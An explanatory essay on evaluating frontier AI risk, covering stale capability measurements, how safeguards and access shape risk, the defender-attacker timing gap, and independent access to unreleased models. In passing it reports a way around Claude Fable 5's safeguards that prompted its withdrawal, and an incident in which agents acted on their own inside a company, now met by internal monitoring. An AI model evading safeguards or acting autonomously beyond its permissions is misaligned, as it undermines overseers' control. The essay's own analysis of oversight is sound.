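A good measurement can be out of date by the time it is published. Active Site's laboratory trial, the largest of its kind, tested models from mid-2025. Active Site published the results in February 2026, when the newest of those models were six months old. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons would have become 3.2 times as long in those six months, and would be about 22 times as long after 16 months, in December 2026. At the original doubling time of seven months, they would be 1.8 times as long after six months and 4.9 times as long after 16.

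These are increases in software horizons, and nobody knows how they translate into help for a novice in a laboratory. The trial's result may still be nearly right if manual skill is the main obstacle, but it may be badly out of date if the main obstacle was the models' errors in choosing DNA sequences.

Running a large trial every six months would shorten the delay but not remove it. If each trial took another six months to report, the latest published result would always cover models 6 to 12 months old, or 1.7 to 3.3 doublings behind. Righetti's METR post also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and observe how they performed as new models came out.

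Tests of models on their own are quicker to run, but models can become too capable for a test before it has been much use. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building the network that GPT-6.2 Astra attacked, and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which followed about two months later, succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Engadget reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

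A developer could give each safety judgement an expiry date based on how fast abilities are growing. If a model's time horizon is a quarter of the dangerous length, its successors would reach that length in two doublings, or about seven months at the faster rate.

### Safeguards, access and defence

Two products with the same measured ability can pose different risks. thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Judging the safety of either product requires considering who can use it and how easily they can get around its safeguards.

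The judgement can therefore change even when the model's abilities do not, as happened with an earlier version, Claude Fable 5. The US government made Anthropic withdraw it three days after its release because of a newly reported way around its safeguards, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's protections against use in cyberattacks. The result shows what someone could do with a stolen copy or special access, so it probably overstates what most of the public could do. The institute also considers the result a minimum for the model's ability, because the model's behaviour suggested it could do more. This doesn't offset the overstatement, which comes from the difference in access.

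Safeguards against outside misuse also do not prevent a model from acting on its own inside the company that made it, as in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools internally, and the monitoring system can alert people who can stop the work.

Defenders benefit from the same abilities as attackers. Astra can help companies find weaknesses sooner, but it also makes them easier to exploit, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. OpenAI warned that its security checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defence. It offers less restricted versions to approved users, but defenders who can't get approval can't use them.

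A model that helps attackers and defenders equally in finding a flaw can still leave defenders worse off. Suppose each side needs 20 days to find the flaw, after which attackers need 15 days to build an attack and defenders need 10 days to install a fix. Defenders finish on day 30 and attackers on day 35. Now suppose a model cuts the search to 2 days for both sides and the time to build the attack to 1 day, but installing the fix still takes 10 days. Attackers finish on day 3 and defenders on day 12, so the network is exposed for nine days.

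An uplift trial that tested only attackers would not measure how much a model helps defenders. Researchers could measure both by assigning people to attack or defend the same simulated network, with and without a model, and recording how long the network stayed exposed. To evaluate safeguards, they could record how long skilled testers take to get around them and how often the safeguards block legitimate defenders.

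### Unreleased models

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and outsiders can examine it during that time only if the company agrees. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as voluntary. Mother Jones reports that rules for independent audits are taking shape in state laws, White House agreements and Congress, but that for now access depends on company policy.

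An assessment made for a release can miss the models that matter most. METR received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. METR's estimate that progress had doubled was about another internal model, which thezvi considers close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also included an internal OpenAI model. Someone who studied only public models would have had no direct evidence about any of these models.

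Outsiders who depend on a company's invitation may also hesitate to criticise it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future and that this influenced decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them but provided about $400,000 of free model use for the work. One co-author of METR's Anthropic assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's current rules would require that person to withdraw from the work.

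Repeated access improved the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and it supplied a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate what caused such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. If outsiders had a legal right to test a company's most capable internal models at fixed intervals, they could carry out routine assessments without waiting for the company to invite them or release the models.
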